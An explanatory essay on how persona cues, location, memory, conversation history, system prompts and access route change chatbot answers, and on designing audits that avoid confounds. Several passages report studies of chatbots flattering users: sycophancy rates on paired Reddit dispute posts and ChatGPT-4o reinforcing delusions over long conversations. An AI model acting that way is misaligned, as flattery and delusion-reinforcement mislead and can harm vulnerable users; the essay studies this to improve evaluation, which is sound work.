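# How a user's persona, location and conversation history change chatbot answers, and how to keep them from distorting a study

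## What a chatbot's answer depends on besides the question

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a service built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers, journalists and regulators study these services by asking them questions and examining the answers, for instance to check whether the medical advice is sound or whether men and women get the same career tips. The answer depends on both the question and the *context*, which is everything else the model receives: hidden instructions, details about the user, stored memory and the earlier turns of the conversation.

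A chatbot can answer the same prompt very differently when no user is attached. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste prompts into their own accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models with no user attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time with no user attached and 35% of the time in people's own accounts.

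The methods for studying such differences predate chatbots and come from two kinds of audit. In discrimination audits, researchers send employers matched job applications under different names, as the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did in a 2004 study. In audits of personalised web search, researchers ran the same search from different accounts and places and compared the results.

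### One question, sent two ways

A researcher can send a question such as "I have had unexplained weight loss. Should I see a doctor?" through the *API*, the interface that software uses to query a model, or type it into the *chat interface*, the website or app that ordinary users have. A *stateless query* is a question sent with no memory, no user details and no earlier turns. Most standard tests of language models consist of stateless queries.

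The model receives its input as a single piece of text, with markers that show where each message begins and who it is from. OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. The smallest input in that layout is a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a closing marker, and a marker that opens the model's reply. A few lines usually come first, because OpenAI recommends an opening message with the model's name, the date its knowledge ends, today's date and how much reasoning to do before answering. The software that runs the model normally applies this layout, so a researcher who sends a question through a provider may not know exactly what text surrounded it.

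The table compares such a query with the information that might accompany a logged-in user's message. The user is invented, but chatbots can receive the type of information in each row.

| Part of the input | Stateless query | Logged-in user |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A line naming the model, or nothing | More than three thousand words on tone, safety, health topics and the company's products |
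| Date | "Current date: 2026-12-05", or nothing | "Saturday, December 5, 2026" |
| Location | Nothing | "Location: United Kingdom" |
| Standing preferences | Nothing | "Keep it short. No lectures." |
| Stored memory | Nothing | "Is 34, works night shifts. Took up running in September. Mother has a thyroid condition." |
| Earlier turns | Nothing | A message from ten minutes ago about often skipping lunch to stay light for races, and the chatbot's reply |
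| The message | "I have had unexplained weight loss. Should I see a doctor?" | "ive been losing weight n dunno why, shld i see a dr" |

The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the company or a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes some of its own, and several rules in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) bear on the weight-loss question. Claude should keep answers brief and caveats short, and should not suggest a mental-health diagnosis that the user has not raised. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. The invented runner's remark about skipped lunches could trigger that last rule, and the reply about seeing a doctor would then leave out any advice on how much to eat.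 The stateless query includes neither the rule nor the remark.

Copying the published prompt into an API request would not fully close this gap. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and other versions in chats with search turned on. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule he could not find in the published text. According to the model's reply, its apps add further blocks of instructions depending on which features are on, including notes on memory, past chats and search. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic states about unpublished versions.

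The other rows need less explanation.

- **Location.** Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, imitated the location line in two ways: a short user profile with the country's name in it, and a system prompt that begins "You are a helpful assistant for a user in" and then gives the country.
- **Memory.** This means facts or past conversations that a chatbot stores about a user and reuses in later sessions. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Companies differ in what they let in. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that topics such as health stay out of Claude's memory unless the user switches them on, so the mother's thyroid condition might reach one chatbot and not the other.
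- **Earlier turns.** The software sends the conversation again with every new message. In OpenAI's example a user asks what 2 + 2 is and then "What about 9 / 2?", and the second input contains the first question, the first answer and the new question. (It leaves out the reasoning the model wrote before its first answer.) A user's tenth message therefore normally arrives with the previous nine and all the replies.

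Besides the question, the message itself contains *persona cues*, which are any text that signals who the user is. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) sorts these cues into names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and identity that the user states outright. The runner's spelling is a cue of style. The tidy grammar of the stateless query is also one, in a way, because a researcher who removes every other detail about the user still has to write in some style.

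A user's message can contain text the user didn't write. In long conversations, Anthropic appends a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions.

### What the text does not settle

Identical inputs can produce different answers because the software picks words partly at random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so one early word can change the rest of the reply. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. A token with probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T* at temperature *T*. For example, if the model is choosing between "soon" at 60% and "today" at 40% at temperature 1, the probabilities become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and the probability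 of "soon" approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. API users can often choose the temperature, but the company chooses it in the chat interface.

Web search can also change the answer. When a chatbot searches before answering, the model also reads passages from the pages it finds, and those pages can differ from day to day. They can also differ between users who ask the same question, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to word the search. OpenAI gives location and dietary preferences as examples. The runner's search might include "night shift" or "running". The stateless query runs with search off, so the model reads no web pages.

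The answer also depends on which model produces it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of December 2026 free users are moving to GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while paying subscribers can use GPT-6 and its successors. A subscriber who reaches a usage limit may continue with a different model.

The content of a message can also affect which model answers it. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI had started testing a system that switches sensitive and emotional messages to another model, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. If OpenAI's routing still works as Turley described, a frightened version of the weight-loss question could go to a different model from a calm one, and a researcher comparing the answers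 would unknowingly be comparing two models.

Outsiders cannot check everything that affects a chatbot's answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list nine layers between question and answer, from the handling of the typed input to the formatting of the finished reply. They could hold several of these layers fixed and vary a few others. The two they could not observe are how the company's servers process a request and exactly which version of the model is running. They matched each model in the chat interface to the API model with the closest name, but they treat the match as approximate because the same name does not guarantee the same model.

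### Confounds

A *confound* is a factor that varies along with the one a researcher is studying and could explain the result instead. Suppose a journalist wants to know which of two chatbots more readily sends people with unexplained weight loss to a doctor. She asks the first from an account she has used for two years and the second from an account she opened that morning. The first urges a visit this week, and the second suggests waiting a month. The accounts could explain the difference, because the first chatbot may have drawn on an old conversation about her family's medical history. Using new accounts for both chatbots, with memory off, would rule out account history as an explanation.

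The date of a conversation is a less obvious confound. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a new system prompt on 18 January 2026, as Willison notes, but the model kept its name. If a study had put questions to Haiku in Anthropic's app under men's names in the first half of that month and under women's names in the second, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in the answers came from the names or the prompts. Nothing in the study's own records would show that the prompt had changed.

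The Tesla figures are also confounded. The queries with no user attached went through the API at a temperature of 1, and the others went through the chat interface. The two sets therefore differed in user history, system prompt, perhaps temperature, and possibly whether the chatbot searched the web. The gap is good evidence that stateless queries are a poor guide to what users see, but much weaker evidence about the effect of memory.

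In a further test, again through the API, Wang, Ho and Koyejo added an invented description of the user to each question. The recommendations tended to vary even more than those in real accounts. User details alone can evidently produce that much variety, but it remains unclear whether they did so in the real accounts.

### The three parts a context factor can play

The same piece of context, such as the runner's message about skipped lunches, can distort the results of one study and be the subject of another.

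To study how an earlier message changes the answer, a researcher can send the weight-loss question many times with that message in the conversation and many times without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. Any difference beyond the ordinary random variation between answers is the effect of the message.

When a researcher uses real conversations to compare names, some will mention skipped meals, which can be an unwanted influence on the answers. These mentions are a confound if they are more common under women's names than men's. If they are equally common under both, they do less harm, but they still make the answers vary more and a real difference between names harder to see. The simplest remedy is to write the conversations from scratch, so that the message about skipped meals appears in all of them or in none.

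Or it can change the size of another effect, and this is the part that studies most easily miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot recommends a prompt visit to the doctor at these rates:

| | Man's name | Woman's name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of skipped lunches | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Skipped lunches mentioned earlier | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

Statisticians call a factor that changes another effect in this way a *moderator*, and they call the difference between the two gaps, here 18 points, an *interaction*. A researcher who sent only stateless queries would find the gap of 2 points and might well conclude that the chatbot treats men and women alike. Averaging the two gaps gives 11 points, which matches neither row. To detect an interaction, a study has to vary both factors independently, so that every combination occurs. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend such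 crossed designs for persona cues, such as gender and social class, because two cues together may have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Anthropic's rule on disordered eating could contribute to a pattern like the one in the table, even if the model doesn't give women worse medical advice in general. This could happen if the model took skipped lunches as a warning sign more readily when the user had a woman's name, and then talked about eating when it should have talked about seeing a doctor. Sending the question through the API on its own would not reveal this effect.

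## Deciding what the study should estimate

A journalist who wants to know how well a chatbot answers health questions could test it from a brand-new account, average its scores over the accounts people really have, or measure how much one detail, such as the user's age, changes the answers. These are three different studies, and two can rank a pair of chatbots in opposite orders. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. A researcher should choose it before collecting data, because it determines which accounts, places and conversations the study needs.

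### The outcome as a function

The outcome *Y* is whatever the researcher measures about an answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It depends on seven things:

*Y* = *f*(*q*, *p*, *l*, *h*, *a*, *d*, *ε*)

- *q* is the question.
- *p* is the persona, meaning who the user seems to be.
- *l* is the user's location.
- *h* is the history, both earlier turns and stored memory.
- *a* is the access route, such as the API or the chat interface, with the system prompt and settings that come with it.
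- *d* is the date.
- *ε* is chance, mainly the random choice of words.

Nobody can write *f* as a formula, but a researcher can sample it by sending queries and recording the answers. She can't set *ε*, so she has to repeat each query and average the outcomes. Let *c* stand for persona, location, history, route and date together, and let *S*(*c*) be the average outcome over the study's questions and many repeats, with *c* held fixed.

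The phrase "the study's questions" also leaves open which questions the estimate covers. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the exact questions but not on the larger set, because the second comparison has to allow for chance in which questions the test's makers picked.

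### Three estimands

The *fixed-context score* is *S*(*c*₀), where *c*₀ is one context that the researcher chooses and reports, such as a stateless query through the API.

The *population average* is Σ *w*(*c*) *S*(*c*), where *w*(*c*) is the share of real use that happens in context *c*. It assumes that people in different contexts ask the same questions, which is not quite true. Night-shift workers, for example, presumably ask more about sleep. A careful study would therefore weight each combination of question and context by its share of real use.

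The *effect of one factor* is the difference in *S* when only that factor changes. For history, it is *S*(*p*, *l*, with history, *a*, *d*) − *S*(*p*, *l*, without history, *a*, *d*). The effect can depend on the values the researcher chooses for the other factors, as with the man's and woman's names and the skipped lunches, so she should report those values too.

What a study should estimate depends on the decision it will inform. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes how well each model would do if the whole population used it from how well it would do in a particular context. The first is the right basis for comparing models, and the second for recommending a model to one user.

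### Two invented comparisons

All the numbers in these two examples are invented.

In the first, chatbots X and Y answer questions about tenants' rights. Both get 10% of answers wrong when the user is in the United States and 30% wrong when the user is elsewhere. The colleague testing X sends 80% of her queries from US locations. The colleague testing Y works abroad and sends only 30% of his from US locations.

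| | Error in the US | Error elsewhere | Share of queries from the US | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 10% | 30% | 80% | 14% |
| Chatbot Y | 10% | 30% | 30% | 24% |

X's figure is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, and Y's is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24. The two chatbots do not differ at any location, so Y's figure is worse only because of where the colleagues sent their queries from.

The usual fix is *standardisation*, which means applying the same set of weights to both chatbots. With half the weight on the US, both have an error rate of 20%, and their rates would also be equal under any other shared weights. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies this method to public rankings of AI agents and notes its main limit, that every system needs results in every category that carries weight. In one of the data sets, a Llama model had no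 runs in one of four groups of tasks, so Huang could compare all the agents only by dropping that group, which narrowed the comparison to the other three.

Standardising test results to real use also requires assuming that a given profile produces the same results in the test as in deployment. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption when it defines scores that reweight test results to the mix of profiles in deployment. The assumption may well be false if the test's "user in Paris" is a script with an empty account.

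The problem is easier to avoid at the design stage, by sending every chatbot the same questions from the same places. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 legal problems from Reddit, removed the local terms, and put each one to three models as a problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers looked up the laws that the models cited. The rate of false legal information differed significantly between the cities, at least in these models from late 2024. But every model faced the same mix of cities, so the mix could not favour any of them.

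In the second example, chatbots A and B do differ. The scores are out of 100.

| | Without history | With history | Effect of history | Average if 70% of use carries history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 | 80 | −10 | 83 |
| Chatbot B | 87 | 85 | −2 | 85.6 |

A's average is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 = 83, and B's is 0.3 × 87 + 0.7 × 85 = 85.6. A scores 3 points higher on stateless queries, and B scores 2.6 points higher in actual use. Both results are correct because they estimate different quantities. The first two columns are fixed-context scores, the third is the effect of one factor, and the last is the population average.

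The two chatbots tie when 37.5% of use includes conversation history, so a researcher who is sure that the true share is above 40% can conclude that B is better overall without knowing the exact share. Huang calculates the same kind of threshold for real rankings, as the smallest change in weights that would erase a system's lead. If one system is better in every category, no change in weights can erase its lead.

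In published data, reweighting reverses rankings less often than this example might suggest. Huang gave equal weight to each of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, and compared all 45 pairs among the top ten. The score gap changed by at least 2 points in 31 pairs. But under the new weights, the data could not establish a winner in 39 of the 45 pairs, and the result clearly depended on the weighting in only one. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) tried three weightings of 57 school and university subjects on 15 models, which changed the scores but not the order.

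Both of these analyses reweight topics, not user contexts, so they are only a rough guide. Wang, Baumann and colleagues did measure one lead that disappeared when the access route changed. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3% through the API. In the chat interface, Sonnet scored 88.3% and Haiku 89.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

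### Should the answer depend on the user?

A researcher can't tell from the effect of a factor alone whether the chatbot did anything wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher in England changes the user's stated age from 34 to 64 and finds the same shift in the answers to three questions.

| Question | What the researcher counts | Age 34 | Age 64 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
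| "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" | Replies with a wrong year | 10% | 40% | Error |
| "I've lost 6% of my weight in six months and don't know why. What now?" | Replies that recommend urgent investigation | 10% | 40% | Correct, but too small |
| "What should I watch tonight?" | Replies that name a film from before 1980 | 10% | 40% | Disputed |

To sort a question, the researcher can ask whether it has an answer she can check and, if so, whether the right answer depends on the factor being studied. The chatbot's answer should change when the right answer does and otherwise stay the same. If there is no agreed right answer, people will disagree about whether a change in the chatbot's answer is a fault. The researcher has to apply this test to each combination of question and factor, not to whole topics. For example, advice on weight loss should depend on the user's age but not on whether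 the user's name sounds rich or poor.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) say a chatbot may explain a factual answer more simply to a schoolchild than to a professor, but the answer itself should be the same. They started from five sets of questions with short, checkable answers and kept a question only if two automatic classifiers both classified it as objective. This filter removed 14 of 1,000 trivia questions and 191 of 1,000 biomedical ones, so a researcher shouldn't assume that every question with an official answer is objective. Personal details can also make a reply worse even when its facts are correct. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model acting as judge faulted a reply on basic economics for mentioning the user's age and tight budget.

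In law and medicine, the right answer often does depend on who is asking. Doctors in England should offer urgent investigation or a referral to people aged 60 and over who have lost more than 5% of their weight within six months without explanation, according to Primary Care Notebook's *NICE urgent cancer guidance*, a summary of the national guideline. This recommendation doesn't apply to a 34-year-old with the same weight loss, who may well need a doctor too. The age limit differs by symptom, and for jaundice it is 40 in NICE's *Recommendations organised by site of cancer*. The limits also change over time. When NICE consulted on its review in January 2026, its advice on unexplained weight loss made no distinction by age, according to *Suspected cancer* (2026). A study that ran through that spring would have needed separate answer keys for before and after the change.

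The answer key therefore has to depend on the context as well as the question. A California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, and other places have other rules. A good chatbot will show a large effect of location if the researcher measures the *content* of its answers, but no effect if she measures *errors*, scored against the law where the user lives. The 10% and 30% in the example of X and Y are error rates scored this way, so the gap between them is a real fault in both chatbots, even though their users need some difference in content.

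Treating any difference in answers between users as bias is a common mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Each of their own tests has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. In one legal question, for example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. They score both how often a model makes the distinctions it should and how well it avoids those it shouldn't. Their questions are about groups and don't come from members of them, but a study of users could use the same design to detect both a chatbot that ignores age in the weight-loss question and one that gives older people a wrong answer about the Berlin Wall.

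That leaves contested questions and matters of taste. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) identifies these by whether two reasonable people could disagree about which of two replies is better. Some 64-year-olds would enjoy the older films, and others would resent the assumption. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found it hard to tell stereotyping from personalization when recommendations shift with the user's race. More data won't settle these cases, because the disagreement is about values. The researcher can either state her standard in advance, for instance that age should not affect film recommendations unless the user asks for that, or report the shift without calling it bias.

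Some cues give a chatbot both a legitimate and an illegitimate reason to change its answer. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". That signals high status, which shouldn't earn anyone better advice, and a line of work, which may properly shape the advice. A study that changes only the job title can't separate the effects of the two.

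### The dispute over context-free testing

Researchers disagree about how useful stateless queries are. Wang, Ho and Koyejo, whose 800 users got such different answers from their own accounts, argue that testing without context misdescribes what people receive. They also ran 514 exam-style questions for ten simulated users. The gap between a single model's lowest and highest scores was comparable to the 3.7 points separating first place from fifth on a public leaderboard. They conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the rankings.

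They estimate the population average, and for that purpose their complaint about stateless testing seems right. But they don't show enough to support their conclusion about rankings. A wide spread between users of one model doesn't change the rankings by itself, because averaging over many users smooths it out. If history lowered every chatbot's score by five points, the order would stay the same. Rankings change when history lowers some chatbots' scores more than others, as it does with A and B, and a researcher has to test several chatbots with the same set of users to detect this.

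A fixed context makes scores comparable. If two models receive identical input, a difference in their scores can't come from differences in how much their users wrote. Another team can also repeat the test later. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists comparability among its principles for designing an evaluation, alongside matching the conditions of real use as far as is practical. It calls for identical grading in every case, but how strictly other conditions are controlled depends on the evaluation's goal. Limited resources are another reason to fix the context. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends automated tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that these tests can't meet every objective.

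People who defend fixed contexts want to estimate the fixed-context score, or sometimes the effect of one factor, which also requires holding the other factors constant. Much of the dispute goes away once each side names its estimand. The remaining problem is that researchers often measure *S*(*c*₀) through the API and mistakenly report it as what the public gets. Wang, Baumann and colleagues accept API scores as evidence about the configuration tested, and object only to that generalization.

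A stateless query isn't neutral either, because the model may assume a country when the user gives none. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 questions on matters such as tax and unemployment insurance to seven models without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English questions assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese questions assumed China's. Test questions can also reflect a particular kind of user. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined 16 sets of test questions and found American-centred language conventions in them. A stateless score on such questions may be closer to a score for one kind of American user than to a user-neutral score.

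A fixed context does not have to be stateless. A hospital that plans to run a model behind its own system prompt, with memory off, should test that setup, and its fixed-context score will then be close to what its patients get. A regulator looking at a consumer app has no single context to fix, but it could test a handful of common ones and publish the score for each, as in the table for A and B. Readers who disagree about how much of the app's use involves history could then apply their own weights. However, three locations, with and without history, through two access routes, already make 12 contexts, and every question needs repeats in each of them.

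## Asking through the API, the chat interface or real users

A researcher can ask a chatbot the weight-loss question through the API, through the chat interface with accounts opened for the study, or through real users, who paste it into their own accounts and send back the answer. The last method, which researchers call a *field evaluation*, produces answers closest to what people receive, but each answer costs more and the researcher controls less of the context.

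| | API | Chat interface, study accounts | Real users' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: a script can collect thousands of answers a day | Higher: sites limit the number of messages, and some block scripts | Highest: the researcher pays each person, who will answer only a few questions |
| What the researcher controls | The exact text, most settings, often a dated model version | The account, its memory and preferences, the model's name | The question |
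| What is missing compared with real use | The company's system prompt, the app's features, any user history | A real person's history | A question the user would have asked anyway |

The three methods take very different amounts of time, labour and money. Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, collected 1,320 answers to health questions through OpenAI's API in a single day. In the chat interface, Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the sites' defences against bots. At that rate, one pass through their 1,458 prompts takes about 29 hours. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, entered every prompt into the chat interface by hand after their automated queries failed to get through. A company's terms of service may also restrict automated use of its app. For their field evaluation, Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid people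 $12 an hour. They stopped at 13 questions because more people gave up on longer surveys in the pilot, but half of those who started still didn't finish.

### How well API scores carry over to the app

Wang, Baumann and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the API and the chat interface. Between March and May 2026 they tested seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) on nine benchmarks. Six cover general ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The other three cover social bias, expert knowledge and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user beyond what the facts support.

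The researchers tried to keep everything the same except whether a question went through the API or the app. In the app, they turned off memory, chat history, web search and other tools. Gemini's search can't be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the API and the app, with a request not to search. They asked each question five times through each route. Their software prepared every session first and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to fall between the API's answer and the app's. They also had to work around small quirks in the app. For example, one site turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the software entered the text without pasting.

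API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher than app scores on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference. The API score was higher in 40 of these, and the app score was higher in the other two, both of which involved GPT 5.3 Instant.

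The gap between API and app results depends heavily on what the benchmark measures. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and pairs each post with a version that reverses the perspective, so that the poster is now at fault. A model that sides with the poster both times is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. The average gap on this benchmark was about 12 points, compared with less than 2 on school mathematics. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the simple average gap across benchmarks falls from about 3.5 points to 2.4. Studying sycophancy through the API therefore risks a much larger error than studying school mathematics that way.

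Answers in the app were also less consistent. *Test-retest agreement*, the chance that two runs of the same question under the same conditions are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app. The worst case was GPT 5.4 Thinking on the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande, where agreement fell from 96% through the API to 78% in the app. A study in the app therefore needs more repeats than one through the API to reach the same precision.

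The ranking of the seven systems changed too. The rank correlation between the two routes, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was only 0.11 on a benchmark of academic knowledge, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on the expert-knowledge benchmark, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. So a large lead in API scores will probably survive in the app, but a lead of a point or two may not. The researchers advise against comparing the companies directly, because the accounts used to test them were on different kinds of subscription.

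### Why the gap is hard to close

The obvious suspect is the app's system prompt. Wang, Baumann and colleagues took copies of the companies' system prompts that circulate publicly, added them to the API requests for five of the systems, and compared the results with the app again. Test-retest agreement fell to 95.4%, close to the app's level. The accuracy gap stayed. They put its average size, ignoring direction, at 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. (The 45 pairs of scores in their appendix average out lower, at about 3.8 and 4.2 points, but lead to the same conclusion.)

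This doesn't clear the system prompt, because the copies may be incomplete or out of date. The individual results show how much a prompt can do. These are the shares of pairs in which two of the models sided with both posters:

| | API | API with the copied prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |

The prompt moved Claude away from the app's behaviour and made Gemini overshoot it. A researcher who adds a copied prompt to make an API test more realistic may therefore make it less realistic, and would have to test the app as well to find out.

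Other settings explained little. The researchers varied the temperature and a related setting on two benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy. Varying how much the model reasons before answering had a significant effect in one of eight tests. Different accounts with the same company gave similar scores. According to the appendix, the 200 questions in the bias benchmark ran one after another in a single session, although the main text describes a new chat for every question. The researchers reran the benchmark on two systems with a new chat for each question and got nearly the same scores.

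Outsiders cannot inspect the remaining differences between the app and the API, including whether both ran the same version of a model. Some of the gap may therefore come from two different models with the same name. GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points across the nine benchmarks when both ran through the API, which is about the size of GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap between the app and the API.

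### Longer conversations

A chatbot does not always behave worse in the app than through the API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. They wrote up 56 conversations, using each of 14 opening messages with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both through the API and in the app. In one opening message, the user feels that overheard conversations and advertisements are answering their thoughts. A second language model played the user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next.

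Two assistants marked every harmful behaviour in the replies (flattery, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing a delusion, bad advice) and every helpful one (disagreeing, calming, changing the subject, suggesting outside help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. The table gives the average scores, plus or minus one standard error.

| | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, harmful | 12.70 ± 1.48 | 7.40 ± 1.33 |
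| ChatGPT-4o, helpful | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 2.39 ± 0.72 |
| ChatGPT-5, harmful | 1.95 ± 0.65 | 2.26 ± 0.42 |
| ChatGPT-5, helpful | 5.05 ± 0.80 | 3.22 ± 0.66 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but this evidence is weak. The difference in its harmful behaviour, 0.31, is smaller than the standard error of either score, and the difference in helpful behaviour could also be chance with only 14 conversations per cell. Still, the ChatGPT-4o result alone rules out estimating app behaviour with a simple correction, such as subtracting a few points from every API result.

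The route also changed the size of the improvement between models. ChatGPT-5 was less harmful than ChatGPT-4o by either route, but the drop was 10.8 points through the API and 5.1 in the app. A researcher with only API data would have reported about twice the improvement that this test found in the app. In the terms used earlier, the route moderates the difference between the models.

ChatGPT-4o at first reinforced delusions far more through the API than through the chat interface, but the gap had closed after about 15 turns. Testing only the opening replies would have overstated the difference in long conversations.

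### Models that change under the same name

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark whose creator had run the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but far more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, although the model's name in the API was the same. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain the reversal.

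OpenAI describes the name in question, "gpt-5-chat-latest", as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it is likely to change, perhaps without an announced date. Many API models also come in versions with a date in the name, which are supposed to stay fixed. Using a dated version lets another team repeat the test later, but the app may be running a different model by then. The "latest" version follows the app more closely, but a result from August may not apply to the model behind that name in October.

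The chat interface usually offers no dated versions, so a study that uses it should be short and should report its collection dates along with the model's name. If collection has to take months, asking a small fixed set of questions every week would at least show whether the chatbot changed during that time.

### Refusals and safeguards

A company may add safeguards to its app that the API lacks. AI Forensics reported in *(S)elected Moderation* (2024) that the election safeguards on Gemini's website were missing from its API version. A test of election answers through the API would therefore have missed those safeguards.

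Lipphardt and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a broader range of topics. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on sensitive topics, such as religion, politics and crime, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the web interface. They then asked people and other models which answer in each pair was more *moderated*, meaning more filtered or restricted. GPT-4o rated the web answers as moderated 18% of the time for both chatbots, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the API.

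These differences are nine statements and five statements, and both could be due to chance because the study collected only one answer per statement from each route. A separate classifier found a much larger gap, labelling 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, but it also labelled far more answers as moderated overall. The graders agreed poorly about moderation, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

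The placement of an instruction also confounds the comparison between the API and the web. The researchers added the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" to every query, putting it in the system prompt in the API and in the user's message on the web, since ordinary users can't write the app's system prompt. The instruction may affect a model's answers more in one place than in the other. They could have avoided this by putting the sentence in the user's message on both routes or by leaving it out.

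The same issue was central to a public dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and search tools on voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers by late October. McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that about 14% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

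Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its API, where some of Claude's election safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web. The objection is plausible, given the earlier case of Gemini, but it doesn't show that the error rate would have been lower in the app. The testers' reply is the right kind of evidence, and separate error rates for the API and the web, on the same questions and dates, would settle the question. If the testers reached Claude partly through the API and its rivals only through their websites, the ranking also reflects differences in how the chatbots were accessed, not just their quality.

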